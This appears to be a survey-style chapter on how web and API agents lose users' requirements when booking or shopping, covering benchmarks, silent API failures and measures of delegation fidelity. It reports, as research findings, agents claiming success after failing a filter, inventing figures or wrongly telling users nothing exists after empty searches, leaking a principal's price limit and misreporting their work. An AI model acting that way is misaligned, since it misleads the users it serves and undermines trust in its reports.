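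### How newer shopping agents do

Those agents are old, and better training and tools have since removed many of their failures. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters by letting it practise on live websites. It completed 64% of DeepShop's tasks, twice Browser Use's score, though Amazon's pages may have changed in the year between the two tests. The model can drag, and after each action it receives a short description of what changed on the page, for instance that the text in a box differs from what it tried to type.

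Better instructions can also help. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) shows one agent's instructions for a shop's administration pages before and after a revision. The original instructions were to use the "Filters" button if keyword search failed. The revised ones were to always use the button, avoid keyword search, and click "Apply Filters", because typing text into a filter doesn't apply it. This rule works well where the site has a field for the requirement. But on a hotel site with no field for quietness, it would discourage the agent from searching the descriptions for "quiet".

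Agents can act as if they have set a filter when they have not. In an example from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent had to search a code-sharing site for "api" and show only TypeScript projects. It clicked "TypeScript" in one project's listing instead of the option in the filter menu. The list stayed unfiltered, but the agent sorted it, starred the top project and reported success.

By 2026, a strong model could reliably fill in an ordinary checkout form. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in four imitation electronics shops. In a later version of the test, GPT-5.4, given a text outline of each page, completed every task that asked it only to put named products in a basket or to buy the product on a given page, including filling in the delivery and billing forms. With screenshots alone, it completed 79% of these tasks.

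Finding the right products was harder. GPT-5.4 completed at most 64% of searches with vague requirements, 63% of searches for the cheapest offer, and 75% of tasks that required finding the cheapest offer for a named product and buying it. One missing or extra product meant failure. On the vague searches, the model averaged 88% precision and 83% recall. *EComAgentBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, they did best when a request stated the product's attributes outright. Requests that implied the attributes through general knowledge or combined several constraints were among the hardest. A hotel agent would likewise handle "no steps" more easily than "she's just had her knee done".

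Setting several controls correctly is also difficult on specialised sites. For *SGR-Bench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about public data, such as environmental measurements and official statistics. The evidence for each answer appears only after the agent has chosen the right filters, views or date ranges. They tested 11 systems, including agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the best scored 66% on a measure that combines precision and recall. In the 156 failed runs they examined, the agents had often reached a relevant site. In 37% of these failures the agent had drifted to the wrong scope, and in 28% it had applied a criterion that didn't match the question. Only 10% failed at assembling the final answer. The test left out questions that a baseline model could already answer reliably, so agents would probably do better on everyday sites.

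Some preferences have no filter. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) used real Amazon customers' purchases and reviews to write a description of each customer's tastes and a checklist of their priorities, covering brand, price, reviews, function, looks, and service such as delivery. Agents received the description and recommended products from anywhere on the web, and a language model compared those products with the checklist. The best system's recommendations met 38% of the checklist items when the user wanted a particular product, and about 30% when the user named only a type of product.

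Given an exact product title, Claude Sonnet 4 found the right brand and type 86% of the time, but its recommendations met only 38% of the checklist, so finding the product was not the main obstacle. Part of the shortfall came from the 30% of its recommendations that linked to missing or irrelevant pages. Price was a common problem for all the systems. The researchers suggest that agents struggle to add up costs that a site shows in different places, as a requirement like "under $50 including shipping" can demand. The systems date from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

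Kim and colleagues also tested how much a query reveals about a person's preferences. They gave a language model two products the same person had bought, asked which one suited that person better, and checked its answers against the person's ratings. The model was right 54% of the time with only the query, barely better than guessing, and 81% of the time with the checklist. The 81% figure may overstate the checklist's value, because the researchers drew the products from the histories the checklists were based on.

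### Tests in which every answer fits

In *FormFactory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built web forms, such as loan applications and bug reports, to test agents. For most of the forms, they first generated correct values from the form's list of fields, then had a language model write a description containing those values. The agent had to fill in the form from the description.

Clicks and values were scored separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right value for 99% of the drop-down lists but never clicked on one correctly. A value counted as right if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if the model hadn't put it in the correct field. On whole forms, no model scored above about 1% for clicks, while the highest score for values was 73%.

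FormGym uses images of paper-style forms, including American car loan applications. Toles and colleagues invented four applicants to fit the loan forms and made sure that each applicant's details included every answer the forms required. They chose four because most of the multiple-choice questions had four or fewer options.

Claude 4 placed none of the loan answers correctly when it worked on its own from a written description. When the researchers told it where each field was, it got 74% right in one attempt and 90% when it could make corrections. Its main difficulty was finding the right place on the page. The scores ignored fields that should have stayed empty, so they didn't directly penalize an agent for filling them in.

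Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, introduced FormFillBench, which does check blanks. It has 327 spreadsheet forms. Agents fill in 200 of them from a written instruction and the other 127 from supporting files such as emails and tables. An entry is correct only if the right value is in the right cells, and a form is correct only if every entry is, including those that should be blank. The researchers' own system, running on a small Gemini model, did best:

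| Source of the answers | Correct entries | Forms with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 60% | 16% |
| Supporting files | 67% | 43% |

The system left required fields blank more often than it filled fields that should have stayed blank. On the forms with written instructions, it filled 71% of the fields that needed an answer, and 97% of the fields it filled did need one. One of the simpler systems had the opposite problem, as only 8% of the fields it filled needed an answer.

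In all three tests, the correct entry for each field exists before the agent starts. The agent has to find it, sometimes piece it together, and put it in the right place. The tests therefore mostly measure copying, and can't show whether a field can hold the person's situation. If FormFactory's method produced a case about the mother, the form would supply the value "accessible: yes", and a language model would turn it into "My mother needs an accessible room". Her two steps would never come up, because no value on the form could have produced them. FormFillBench's blanks don't cover her case either, because they mean that the sources don't supply an answer, whereas the agent has exact information about what she can manage.

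To test cases like hers, researchers would have to describe the person's situation without looking at the form. They would then judge what the hotel would do in response to each available answer, and give credit to an agent that reported that none of the answers fit well.

The scoring rules for some web tests discourage sensible workarounds when a site's filters don't match the request. *Ego2Web* (2026) fails an agent that selects "2+ beds" when the task calls for exactly two. It also fails one that sets a price range of $0 to $200 instead of $25 to $200, although the wider range includes everything the user wanted and the agent could read the results and discard the rest. *FocusMem* (2026) reproduces the instructions for the automatic judge in another test, Online-Mind2Web. That judge also requires exact filters with a visible effect, and it doesn't read the agent's final answer, so an agent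 would get no credit for explaining there why no filter matched and how it had checked the listings instead. These rules are useful for catching agents that skip a filter they should have used, but where the site has no exact filter, they penalise the wide search that would best preserve the request.

### When no answer fits

An agent that can't state the mother's needs on the form can still choose the nearest value, but it should judge which value is nearest by the likely result. "Yes" is the better request because the hotel is then unlikely to put her upstairs, even though "no" may describe her better, since she walks and can manage two steps. This reasoning doesn't extend to declarations, such as the one on the insurance form, where the nearest available answer is still false.

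A notes field can hold details that the box can't: "Can manage two steps but not a flight of stairs. Doesn't use a wheelchair. Needs a quiet room." The note helps only if somebody reads it before assigning the room. If the note and the box conflict, the hotel's software will probably act on the box, so the agent should tick "yes" and use the note to explain. It should also ask for a reply and treat the request as unsettled until one comes.

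Leaving the field blank is honest if the site records a blank as "unknown". The agent may be able to check how the blank was recorded on the summary page before it confirms the booking. If the summary shows "Accessible room: no", the site has turned the blank into a wrong answer.

Phoning or emailing the hotel avoids the form's categories. The agent can ask how many steps there are, whether they have a handrail and which rooms face away from the road. This takes longer, and the person who answers may not know. Asking is most useful before booking, while the agent can still choose another hotel.

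If the agent can only continue by making a false statement, or if a doubtful answer would commit the user to a nonrefundable payment, it should leave the form filled in but unsubmitted and tell the user which field doesn't fit.

For the mother, the agent could search with the "accessible" filter off, read the listings and email the two or three most promising hotels. Once a hotel confirms that she would have to climb no more than two steps, the agent can book a refundable room there, tick "yes" and repeat the details in the notes. It should leave the insurance to the user.

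## API parameters and constraints that vanish without an error

A person filling in a form can see the options in its menus, and many forms reject invalid entries. An API may give an agent neither kind of help. If the agent sends a value the server doesn't recognise, the server may ignore it and return a normal-looking list of results.

### A valid call with the wrong meaning

When a model fills in an API call, it has the schema to go by. Part of a hotel schema might look like this:

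```
"access": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Access features, e.g. 'lift'"
}
```

The schema requires only that the value be a string, so if the model writes `access: "step-free"`, it passes a schema check. But suppose the server recognises only `lift`, `level_entrance` and `adapted_bathroom`. The schema gives one of these values as an example, and the model has guessed wrong about the others.

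Model developers can guarantee the form of a tool call. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking system that needs the number of passengers. With the strict setting on, the model always supplies the number 2 rather than the word "two". OpenAI offers a similar setting, but neither checks whether the number of passengers is correct.

Models also put wrong values into valid calls when they lose track of earlier steps. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models often wrote calls with correct syntax but wrong or outdated values. For example, a hotel agent might still send 9 March after the user moved the stay to 16 March. Restating the earlier values at each step raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. That remedy can't help with `access`, because the right value was never in the model's text.

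### Four calls to one people-search service

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, measured what commercial APIs do with calls like this. They reached the APIs through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through a single connection, and all four authors list Monid as an affiliation. Their opening example is a search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees:

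| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

Every call returned status 200, the standard web code for success, and no error message.

The call that found 28,417 people used the vendor's spelling for both values. Writing `vice_president` instead of `vp` returned an empty list, which could be mistaken for a finding that no company of that size had a vice president. Writing the company size with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884 people, the same number as leaving the size out, so the server evidently ignored it. If 28,417 is the right count, about 82% of the people on the longer list worked at companies of the wrong size.

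Li and colleagues consider the long list more dangerous than the empty one, because a careful reader might at least question a zero.

Both mistakes involve translation loss, because the interface allowed a better call. The hyphen also caused execution loss, since the call specified a company size but the server returned companies of every size.

### Kinds of silent failure

| Name | What happens | Hotel example |
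|---|---|---|
| Silent empty result | The server doesn't recognise a value and returns nothing, although suitable records exist | `access: "step-free"` returns no hotels |
| Silent drop | The server ignores a constraint and returns a plausible list without it | `access: "step-free"` returns every hotel in Leeds |
| Silent coercion | The server reads the value as something else | `09/03/2027` returns rooms for 3 September |
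| Semantic downgrade | The agent weakens the request to fit the documented vocabulary | The agent sends `access: "lift"` and gets a hotel with a lift and six steps at the front door |

In a semantic downgrade, unlike the other cases, the server does exactly what the call specifies, but the agent dropped part of the user's request before making the call.

### Detecting a discarded filter

A single response can't reveal a silent drop, so Li and colleagues compared three calls for each parameter:

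- $C$, a base call without the parameter
- $A$, the same call with a valid value for it
- $B$, the same call with an altered value that a model might plausibly write, such as a synonym or a different format

They gave each response a signature consisting of the number of results and the identities of the first five. If the server or Monid rejected $B$, they recorded an honest error. If $B$ matched $A$, the server had interpreted the variant correctly. If $B$ was empty and $A$ wasn't, they recorded a silent empty result, and if $B$ matched $C$, a silent drop. Anything else counted as silent coercion. In the people search, the call with `51-200` ($B$) matches the call without a size ($C$), so it counts as a silent drop.

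The test works only if a valid value changes the results. If $A$ matches $C$, the filter may have no effect on that search, or the server may ignore it every time. Li and colleagues left out 42 of their 135 parameters for this reason, so they may have undercounted silent drops. Live data can also shift between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, moments later, 3,216,042. Because such shifts can look like coercion, the researchers excluded 37 altered calls to five unstable endpoints.

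Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, have the harness run a different check during ordinary use. For a search $F$ and a further condition $c$, the results that meet the condition and those that don't should add up to the total:

$$N(F \land c) + N(F \land \lnot c) = N(F)$$

where $N$ is the count the API returns. Suppose 60 hotels pass the price filter. If `step_free: true` returns 60 and `step_free: false` also returns 60, the sum is 120 and the server has ignored the condition. Incomplete records can cause a false alarm, however. If 20 hotels are step-free, 25 aren't and 15 never answered the question, the sum is 45 even though the filter works.

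### Which mistakes produced an error

Li and colleagues scored 219 altered calls across 27 vendors. They called a rule machine-checkable if the schema stated it in a form software can enforce, such as a list of legal values or a numeric limit. Other rules appeared only in prose descriptions. Excluding variants that the server interpreted correctly, all 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable rule returned an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a prose-only rule failed silently.

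Monid's own software raised 110 of those 111 errors, before the calls reached any vendor. It checks each call against the schema, so it catches only violations of rules in the schema. The contrast shows that this check works, but not that vendors with better schemas handle mistakes better. An agent that skips the check might still get a silent failure from those vendors. The result also favours the kind of service Monid sells, although a harness could run the same check itself. The 44 silent failures still reflect how the vendors' APIs behave. However, they come from a sample of cheap, read-only endpoints, and several altered calls often tested the same parameter, so 44 of 61 is only a rough guide to APIs in general.

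Monid's error messages identified the faulty parameter and listed its legal values. The 14 rejections from vendors indicated only that the input was invalid, so an agent could not tell what to correct.

To see how often schemas leave rules out, Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable rule, and 7.5% had a list of legal values. Many of the rest, such as a guest's name, need no such rule. But 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema. Only 0.3% of public parameters had a list of legal values given only in prose, compared with 2.4% on Monid. The researchers suggest this difference arises because many public schemas come straight from the program code, which already contains the list, while people write descriptions for agents by hand.

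Dip and colleagues, who have no connection with Monid, found similar behaviour in 15 public research APIs. They sent each API two or three plausible misspellings of a filter's name. Ten APIs ignored at least one misspelled filter and returned the unfiltered count without a warning. In the worst case, the chemistry database ChEMBL reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. The test shows that many APIs can fail this way, but not how often agents cause such failures.

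### Twelve models and a vocabulary with one example

Li and colleagues measured how often agents run into these failures by giving twelve models tasks in everyday English, such as finding information security staff at US companies, and sending the resulting calls to a live service. The experiment covered three parameters whose rules appeared only in prose. For two of them, the description listed all or nearly all of the accepted terms, and only 9 of 178 calls failed silently. For the third, the person's department, the description gave only one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. All 88 calls that used this parameter failed. For instance, models wrote `information_security` when the server's term was `it`.

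The researchers then put the vocabulary into the schema as a list of legal values and changed nothing else. Silent failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

A search can still be wrong when there are no silent failures. The paper prints 17 of the accepted departments, which include `it`, `product` and `research` but nothing for engineers, although one task was to find them. A model that sees the list could pick an accepted term and get plausible results for the wrong people. When the task was to find vice presidents, models wrote `executive` in 20 of 22 calls. Li and colleagues count this as correct, and it was the closest accepted term, but it presumably covers chief executives too. Listing the accepted values makes this expressive loss visible but doesn't reduce it.

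A smaller experiment by Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, had a similar result. An open model, Qwen3-32B, answered 72 questions about simulated factories. It invented 43% of its identifiers when it could enter any text, and none when the schema listed the legal ones. Earlier, during development, the model had looked up a bonding station under the made-up name `BOND-1`, received an empty result and reported that the station had no defects, when it actually had the most on the line that week. Chethan, who works at Siemens, points out that the 0% follows from the design, because the software rejects any identifier that isn't on the list.

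### Filling in what nobody could know

Models can also do damage by setting too many parameters. When Li and colleagues showed them the people-search service's full 20-parameter schema, some models filled in fields whose values they couldn't have known. One such field was the pagination cursor, a code the server issues to mark a place in a long list. Two models filled in an unknowable field in every call, while five never did. Another put `*`, a wildcard the documentation doesn't mention, into every field it could see. The tasks needed three parameters, but models set 5.4 on average and as many as 17.

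The researchers therefore showed the models only the three relevant parameters in the main experiment. That made the effect of each description easier to measure, but also made the task easier than ordinary use. Anthropic's *Define tools* likewise warns that Haiku models may infer missing parameters, and recommends a larger model that asks for clarification when needed. In a hotel search, an agent that added `stars: 4` because the field was there would exclude a quiet three-star hotel with level access, without the user knowing that the search had a minimum star rating.

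### The certified car

When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more vendors, none of the 355 calls returned an empty result without an error. One vendor's language parameter listed no values, but the models still wrote `en` and `fr` because these are standard codes. The other vendor sold cars and described its condition parameter as "used or new". When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, which a dealer or manufacturer has inspected and guaranteed, all 23 calls passed `used`. The server returned 21 plausible cars and no error.

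This is the paper's evidence for semantic downgrade. The server would also have accepted `cpo`, for "certified pre-owned", but the description omitted it. The three-call test can't detect the problem because `used` is a valid value and the filter works correctly, so someone has to compare the results with the request. Adding the full vocabulary to the schema removed the downgrade here too, from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176.

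This counts as translation loss, but it would be harsh to blame the model for choosing `used`, since nothing it could read mentioned `cpo`. The agent could still have told the user that it had searched all used cars. The evidence is limited because all 23 cases come from one request and one misleading description.

### What the agents told their users

Li and colleagues also let agents read the real responses, try again and write an answer. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result caused by the vocabulary. Asked how many people work in engineering roles at US companies, one agent replied that there were none. Another answered "5–7 million" from memory, although its search had found nothing. In 41% of the 94 runs the agent wrongly told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. In 12% it invented a figure. Most answers included a caveat, but a user who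 reads "I found no step-free hotels, though the data may be incomplete" can't tell whether there are no such hotels or the search missed them.

Only 11 of the 94 agents tried another value, and none recovered. One tried `security` and then `cybersecurity`, a sensible search for synonyms that would not have led to the value `it`. Another removed the department filter, received 42,619,384 unfiltered records, and tried another word.

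An explicit error makes a large difference to whether the user gets an honest answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value. Under a typical commercial prompt, none of the model's answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value blacked out. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the rate of dishonest answers across all types of failure from 14.1% to 0.9%. But those tools returned data that was visibly missing or damaged. When an API silently drops a parameter or constraint, the data looks fine, so a model could write "OK" in good faith.

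Even a correct warning may not stop an agent from reporting a wrong result. Dip and colleagues built a catalogue designed to return wrong counts. Seven open models gave the user a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without a warning, and in 70.1% when the harness warned them that the result had failed a check. When the harness withheld the number instead, the rate fell to 1.7%, but the agents then mostly answered that the count couldn't be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Newer models varied in how they responded to the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly.

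### Documentation with one rule missing

An API that applies every parameter it receives can also mislead an agent, if the documentation leaves out what a value means. Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, built 20 tools with one planted defect in each description and wrote 344 tasks with known answers. Nine descriptions omitted something about what the result meant, five a rule about how parameters depended on one another, four an unusual convention for writing a value, and two a limit on how the tool could operate. A hotel API would have the most common kind of defect if it returned prices before tax and its description didn't mention this. The agent would book a room at £110, and the bill would be over the user's £120 limit.

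Across 2,644 sessions with the defective descriptions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 1,597 wrong answers. Of these, 857 (54%) came from sessions with no rejected call, refusal or retry, so the record contained no sign of a problem. For the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, half of the wrong answers were silent in this sense. Huang chose defects likely to cause silent errors, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary documentation causes them.

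Accurate descriptions solved nearly all of the problem. Huang scored each set of descriptions by the number of calls the model needed, counting every wrong answer as the maximum of 25 calls. Luna's score was about 13 times the ideal with the defective descriptions and about 1.2 times the ideal with the accurate ones. A stronger model helped less, since Sol overcame the defect unaided in only four of the 20 tools.

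### Would one more line of schema be enough?

Li and colleagues conclude that "the fix is one line of schema rather than a better model." For the hotel parameter, it would be this:

```
"enum": ["lift", "level_entrance", "adapted_bathroom"]
```

The evidence supports listing the allowed values in the schema when the vocabulary is short and fixed. All twelve models failed on the department parameter with the original schema, and adding the list removed those failures. The model can choose a valid term from the list, and if it writes something else, the harness can reject the call and show it the options.

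More capable models make fewer errors when API documentation is wrong, but they still need accurate documentation. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. The seven open models reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for three GPT-5.6 models. The GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes when the documentation was correct.

Somebody also has to know the rule before adding it. Huang cites an earlier study of 5,334 parameters that had rules, in which 86.2% of the rules appeared only in the program code. Outsiders who can't read the vendor's code have to guess, as Li and colleagues did when they recovered the department vocabulary by trying one term after another. One of Huang's automated methods rewrote descriptions using only the existing schema and closed just 1% of the gap between the defective descriptions and the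 ideal.

A partial check can miss a mistake. When Dip and colleagues had the harness reject unknown parameter names, wrong answers from the open models on the nine APIs fell from 89.8% to 21.0%. But when the documentation gave the right name and the wrong date format, every answer was wrong despite the check. A list of legal inputs also doesn't define what an output means, which was the problem in nine of Huang's 20 tools.

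The line of schema does not help when the interface has no parameter for what the user wants. Huang found an example in a widely used test of tool calls, where the correct answer for one tool required a nickname but the schema had no field for it. The user supplied a nickname in seven of the eight requests. Neither GPT-5.6 model got any of the eight right, and rewording the descriptions could not have changed that.

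The mother's need for quiet raises the same kind of problem. An agent that adds `quiet: true` to the call may get an ordinary list back and treat the hotels on it as quiet. When Li and colleagues sent five endpoints a parameter that didn't exist, four ignored it and returned normal results. A harness that rejected the unknown parameter would at least show the agent that the search couldn't filter for noise. The agent could then drop the parameter and read guests' reviews instead.

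## Measuring delegation fidelity

An agent that sends `quiet: true` to a server that ignores it may still book a quiet room. The booking is a success if judged only by the room, but the log would show that the agent got lucky. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of delegation fidelity should capture the outcome or how the agent reached it, and some would ask the user instead.

### Three definitions

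*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review article in AI and Society, defines fidelity in its Delegated Agency Theory as how well users think an agent's behaviour matched the "delegation contract" they believe they set. Four features of the design should raise fidelity: a well-specified contract, an agent whose abilities suit the context, a clear view of what the agent is doing, and a way to recover from mistakes. The article also proposes a user Delegation Quality Index to measure the quality of the design. A high score would mean that conditions favoured fidelity, but it wouldn't show whether the agent carried out a particular task faithfully. The article leaves the index's validation to future work.

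This definition suits a company that wants to know why customers stop using its agent, but it is less useful for protecting the mother. If the confirmation says "accessible room", the user will believe the agent did as it was told, and perceived fidelity will stay high until the mother reaches the front door. Perceived fidelity can also be unfairly low, because a user who wrongly remembers mentioning the bath will think the agent ignored them.

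*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents for a customer, defines fidelity by results. It asks how faithfully the finished agent serves the customer's requirement on cases that the builder has not seen. In simplified form,

$$F = V \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mu]$$

where $\mu$ is a grade between 0 and 1 for how well one result satisfies the requirement, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over cases and repeated runs. $V$ is 1 if the delivered agent respects the non-negotiable conditions, such as changing only what it has permission to change, and 0 if it breaks any of them. A single breach therefore reduces the whole score to zero.

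A third approach is to judge the agent's conduct against its authority. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. The principal's instructions set a limit the agent must never exceed, a range of offers it may accept alone, and a range it must ask about first. Liu took the agent's duties from American agency law. "Faithful success" requires the correct outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

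Across 17 open models, faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. Models often revealed the principal's limit to the other side. If an agent booking a hotel room wrote "she can pay up to £120" to a hotel that would have accepted £95, the room would probably cost £120. The booking would still be within budget, so someone checking only the outcome would find nothing wrong.

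Ranking the models by how often they reached an agreement still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by faithful success. Counting agreements could therefore help someone choose between models, but it couldn't show whether a particular agreement was faithful. Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning and tested none of the leading commercial ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the best current agents would perform.

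Liu scored logs of what the agents did, which is harder than asking a model what it would do but more reliable. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging whether a proposed action needed approval.

Of the three definitions, the conduct definition is closest to what the user meant to authorise. But unlike the user booking the hotel, Liu's principals had written their limits down in full.

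### Success, satisfaction, trust and agency loss

Task success depends on the conditions the tester chose. A test that checks only for a refundable room in Leeds at £120 or less would pass the hotel with six steps. Satisfaction is how the user feels about the result, and a result can be good by luck. Trust is about what the user expects the agent to do in the future, so a user can trust an agent before it has done anything and later lose that trust even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

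Agency loss is a concept from economics and political science. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes it as the difference between the outcome the principal wants and the one the agent achieves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a related idea, "residual loss", from Jensen and Meckling's 1976 work on managers and shareholders. This is the value lost because, even after monitoring, the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would have made.

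Measured as a distance from the ideal outcome, agency loss can penalise an agent for the state of the world. If Leeds has no quiet, step-free hotel near the hospital for £120, even a perfect agent will leave the user short of what they wanted. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper, avoids this by comparing the agent's choice with the best choice its authority allowed:

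$$L = V_J(b^J) - V_J(b^*)$$

Here $J$ is the mandate, a record of what the agent may do on the principal's behalf, and $V_J$ is the value of an action under that mandate. The action the agent took is $b^*$, and $b^J$ is the permitted action with the highest $V_J$. The evaluator judges both actions on the best information available, so misreading a hotel's page doesn't excuse an agent for booking a bad hotel.

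Ferreira scores actions outside the agent's authority separately from this formula. Otherwise an excellent hotel at £130 might make up for breaking the £120 limit. The formula doesn't detect luck, since an agent that picks a hotel at random and happens to get the best one has an agency loss of zero.

### Four requirements out of six

The following scoring example is invented. The agent uses an API with parameters for price, cancellation and access. It sets the price limit, asks for refundable rates and sends `access: "step-free"`, which the server doesn't recognise and silently drops. The agent then books the first hotel on the list without opening its page. The city and dates are correct and don't count towards the score.

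| Requirement | Stated by the user | Encoded in the call | Enforced by the site | Met by the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £120 a night at most | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money back on cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No steps from street to bed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Close to the hospital | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Quiet | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Can wash without climbing into a bath | No | No | No | No |
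| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **2** | **4** |

The room meets four of the six requirements, for an outcome score of 67%, but the process secured only two of them, or 33%. The other two were met by chance: the hotel is quiet and close to the hospital. If half the hotels on the list are close by, a third are quiet, and the two qualities are unrelated, a random choice will have both one time in six.

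The totals also show at which stages intent was lost. The drop from six to five is elicitation loss, because the user never mentioned the bath. The drop from five to three is expressive loss, because the API has no parameter for noise or distance from the hospital. The drop from three to two is execution loss, and also translation loss if the server would have accepted `level_entrance`.

The process score shouldn't depend on the site alone. If the agent had made the same call but then checked a map and read guests' reviews before booking, it would itself have made sure that the booking met the location and quiet requirements, and its process score would have been four. An evaluator therefore has to record who or what checked each requirement. Splitting the outcome by type of requirement, as DeepShop does for products, doesn't provide that information.

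### Which requirements count, and how much

Suppose a second hotel has level access, a walk-in shower and a refundable rate of £110, but is two miles from the hospital on a main road. Like the first hotel, it meets four of the six requirements. The mother could stay there, though she might sleep badly, whereas she couldn't get into the first hotel.

Weights can separate the two hotels. If "no steps" counts for five points and everything else for one, the first hotel scores 4 out of 10 and the second scores 8. But an unreachable room can still earn points for being quiet. The formula in *AgentSWE* prevents this. If price, refund, steps and washing are non-negotiable, and location and quiet are graded, the first hotel gets full marks for location and quiet, but $V = 0$, so its score is 0. If the second gets 0.4 for location and 0.2 for quiet, its score is 0.3.

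Someone still has to decide which requirements are non-negotiable. The user wrote that there "can't be any steps", but the physiotherapist later said that two would be fine, so a strict rule would reject a hotel the mother could use. "At most £120" also sounds absolute, yet the user might gladly pay £125 if every cheaper hotel had stairs. Ferreira warns agents not to settle conflicts between people's preferences by "silently averaging them", and an evaluator who gives every requirement equal weight makes much the same mistake.

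Unstated requirements make the list a matter of judgement. Leaving out the bath raises the first hotel's score from 67% to 80%. Keeping the bath but adding four things that nearly every hotel provides, such as a bed and hot water, has the same effect, because the room then meets eight requirements out of ten. To avoid inflating the score, the evaluator should write the list before seeing the room and publish it with the score. An unstated requirement belongs on the list if the user would have objected on learning that it wasn't met. Whether the agent should have guessed it is a separate question. The agent could infer a problem with baths from the knee operation and trouble with stairs mentioned in the message, but it could not infer an allergy to feather pillows.

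Averaging over cases, as *AgentSWE* does, also reduces the effect of luck. For example, a researcher could run the same request against many different sets of hotels and average the results.

### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what users regard as failures of delegation. The study collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and coding tools. It defines a failure as any behaviour that departs from the user's expectations of how the agent should do the work. An agent can therefore fail even when the task turns out well, and a bad result counts as a failure only if the agent's behaviour caused it.

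The researchers sorted these failures into a 23-category taxonomy called MANDATE and used a language model to apply it to all the posts. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The most frequently reported were continuing without making progress (15%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13%), departing from the expected procedure (12%) and misreporting what the agent had done (10%). Checked against human labels, the model was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures humans had labeled.

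Next, 73 experienced users of agents each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how severe each failure was and how easy it was to notice. Failures rated as more severe tended to be rated as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 categories. For example, bypassing a security control was among the most severe and the hardest to notice. These ratings are partly guesses, because almost half came from people who had never experienced the failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible.

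Mittal and colleagues had asked the participants to recall a failure of their own before showing them any scenarios. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and their answers covered just 14 of the categories. Yet after reading the scenarios, participants reported having experienced failures in every category. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had recalled it unprompted. Neither how often participants recalled a type of failure nor how often it was reported on Reddit was related to how many participants had experienced it. A survey that only asks users what went wrong would therefore poorly measure how common each failure is.

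MANDATE has no category for a constraint that becomes weaker at the interface, as when an agent searching for a hotel replaces "no steps" with `access: "lift"`. The closest category is planning failure, which includes omitting objectives and reframing the goal. "Instruction violation" fits less well despite its name, because it covers explicit rules about how the agent works, such as running tests first. If the agent then tells the user that the hotel is step-free, this could count as confidence miscalibration, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. If it falsely claims to have checked the entrance, that is execution misrepresentation. Booking a non-refundable room without telling the user about the weaker search could count as under-escalation, the failure to seek confirmation before a consequential step.

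None of these fits when the server drops `step-free` and the agent cannot tell. The instructions for classifying posts exclude tool bugs and external system failures. That is reasonable in a study of how agents behave, but it leaves out one way the mother could end up at the wrong hotel. Reddit would also be a poor place to look for such cases, since a user who never learns that the site ignored a filter won't post about it.

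### Regret after a successful task

Users can also object to a task that the agent did well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send emails. After each task, the students rated several aspects of it from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings for three tasks.

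| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

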